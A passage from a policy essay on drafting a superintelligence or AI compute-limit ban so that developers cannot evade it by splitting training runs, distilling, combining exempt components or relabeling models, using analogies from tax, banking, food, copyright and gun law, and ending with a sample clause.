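| Closing a gap only for future conduct | Adapt by the new date | It has to give up a finished model |

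Tax law has a well-developed purpose test. Since 2010, when the test applies to a deal, American taxpayers have kept the tax benefit only if the deal meaningfully changes their economic position and they have a substantial reason for it besides saving tax. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the deal, and good faith is no excuse. The IRS was worried enough about the test that for about a decade auditors needed a senior official's approval to use it. Tax planners leave spreadsheets that show what they wanted, but scientists may leave no evidence as plain. India's claim that its 1974 nuclear test was peaceful shows how hard it can be to disprove a stated purpose.

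Adding projects together can hurt people who never thought about the limit. American banks report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The IRS used this law to seize money from small businesses that simply deposited their cash often. In 2013 it took almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, and later gave it back. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found in 2017 that in 91% of the sampled cases where it could trace the money, people had earned it legally. Securities law treats honest users better. Since 2021 the SEC has generally not combined two share offerings if one ends more than 30 days before the other begins, so a company can usually keep its offerings separate by waiting.

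A notice requirement is the least burdensome of the six clauses. American food law shows what happens without it. Since 1958 it has let companies add a substance to food without approval if experts generally recognise it as safe, and companies may decide this themselves without telling the FDA. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated in 2014 that companies had used about 1,000 chemicals this way without the agency's knowledge. A regulator that receives a short form from every exempt developer can at least look for odd patterns, such as ten new companies at one address. The penalty for a late form should be a fine, because removing the exemption would turn a clerical error into a crime.

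An expiry date forces officials to reconsider an exemption that people have learned to exploit, but honest users may lose it through neglect. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks, but the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time. In 2012 he let the exemption for unlocking newly bought phones lapse, so from January 2013 customers needed their carrier's permission to unlock a new phone and switch networks. Congress restored the exemption in August 2014, after a public petition. Since 2018 officials have renewed uncontested exemptions after a short declaration that people still need them, which removes most of this risk.

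Letting an agency amend the rules speeds up changes only if the agency acts quickly. The DEA can put a new drug in Schedule I for two years after 30 days' notice, but the FDA has missed its deadline for the hemp lists by nine months. Commerce Department officials took about 17 months to restrict the H20, even though they could amend the chip rules themselves. Quick changes also make things harder for honest developers, who can't plan a year of work around a limit that may change in a month. A ban could protect any run that a developer had registered and begun before the change.

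American constitutional law forbids Congress to punish conduct that was lawful when it happened. But keeping something counts as new conduct each day, so a ban can punish people for keeping what they acquired legally. Reed reports that shops will get no extra time to sell the hemp products they already have, and that customers who keep them may be committing a federal crime. Similarly, the federal firearms bureau repeatedly told manufacturers that bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire much faster, were not machine guns, then changed its position in 2018 and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024.

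Advance warning also gives people time to get around a new limit. Hemp customers in Texas stockpiled gummies before the December deadline. AI laboratories with six months' warning of a lower compute limit would rush to train the largest models they could. A new limit should therefore apply to new runs immediately and allow extra time only for finished models.

### Splitting a training run

A developer can evade a compute limit by splitting one training run into ten projects that each stay under it. A regulator can prevent this by counting compute per model, so that a model's total includes every training run its parameters have been through, plus the totals of any models merged into it. The regulator then doesn't need to know why the developer split the training, and honest developers need only keep records, unless they tune a model that was already over the limit.

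Counting by company is stricter. If the drug company retrained its model from scratch every three months, it would use 4 × 3 × 10²⁴, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations in a year and break the limit, although no single model had used more than 3 × 10²⁴. This count would catch a laboratory that trained many separate models to learn from them, but requiring developers to register their runs also reveals this practice and burdens the drug company less.

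Compute is harder to count when a model is distilled from another. If a model trained on another model's answers inherited all of that model's compute, an academic who tuned a small model on a thousand of Google's answers would need to know how much compute Google had used, which Google doesn't publish. Chatbot answers are also all over the internet, so almost any new language model would inherit some compute. Counting only answers that a developer deliberately collected would spare those who train on ordinary web pages, but the academic would still need a number from Google unless the regulator published an estimate for each major model that everyone could rely on.

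### Joining exempt components into a general agent

Someone could also buy a planning program, a coding model and a tool that operates a web browser, each exempt as a narrow system, and connect them into an agent that does all three. American gun law has faced a similar problem with kits of parts that buyers assemble into untraceable guns. In *Bondi v. Vanderstok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law's definition of a firearm covers some of these kits. One of them took a person who had never seen it before about 21 minutes to turn into a working pistol.

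The Court could rely on how readily a kit becomes a gun because most collections of metal and plastic cannot be made into one in 21 minutes. Programmers can connect almost any two AI systems in less time than that, so the same test would make nearly every component illegal. It makes more sense to put the duty on the person who connects them. A component's seller should be liable only if he supplies the parts together or tells customers how to connect them into something the ban forbids.

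Honest firms routinely connect systems. If the hospital links its X-ray classifier to a lawful language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the combination can do nothing dangerous that the language model could not already do, but a strict clause would still require the hospital to prove it. A regulator could remove this burden by publishing a list of ordinary connections that never count as making a new system, such as passing a result to a program that writes it up. The list would help the software firm less, because a model gains new abilities when it can run its own code. The firm would have to test its assistant as a whole, which a careful firm would do anyway.

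### Relabeling a general model as narrow

McFadden's packets show that a label is weak evidence. An advertisement is better evidence, which is why the Analogue Act covers effects that a seller claims, and the new hemp definition covers compounds marketed as having effects like THC's. If a developer tells the government that his model only ranks molecules but tells customers that it can run their business, his marketing is evidence against him. A rule that counts marketing claims does not harm honest sellers, but it does not cover a laboratory that keeps its model for its own use and advertises nothing.

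Inspectors would have to test such a laboratory's model on tasks outside its stated purpose, after removing its filters and giving it a small, published amount of further training. The drug model would pass easily, because it accepts only molecular structures. The airline's booking assistant would fail, because the language model inside it can still write history essays. But if a tuned model has the same legal status as its base, the airline does not need the narrow exemption and never has to take the test.

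### A sample clause

A clause for a superintelligence ban could combine these rules:

- A model's total of operations includes every run that its parameters passed through and the totals of any models merged into it.
- Whoever joins AI systems is responsible for the result as a single system, except for connections on the regulator's published list.
- Labels and contracts do not make a system narrow. The regulator's published test does.
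- If a developer meets all the conditions of an exemption but has arranged the work to defeat its purpose, the regulator may order him to stop.
- He commits a crime under the previous rule only if he knew that the system had a forbidden trait, or ignores the order.

The fourth rule is deliberately vague because nobody can list every trick in advance. The fifth makes that vagueness tolerable. If the drug company faced an extra 1.4% risk that the regulator would stop a $20 million project, its expected loss would rise by $280,000, from $1.5 million to about $1.8 million. If breaking the same vague rule could lead to prison and dissolution, the expected loss would rise to $22.5 million.

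People who expect extinction will object that an order to stop may arrive after the dangerous model exists, and that a laboratory can choose not to find out what it has built. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011) the Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A laboratory that runs a few simple tests, gets reassuring results and looks no further would probably not meet that standard.
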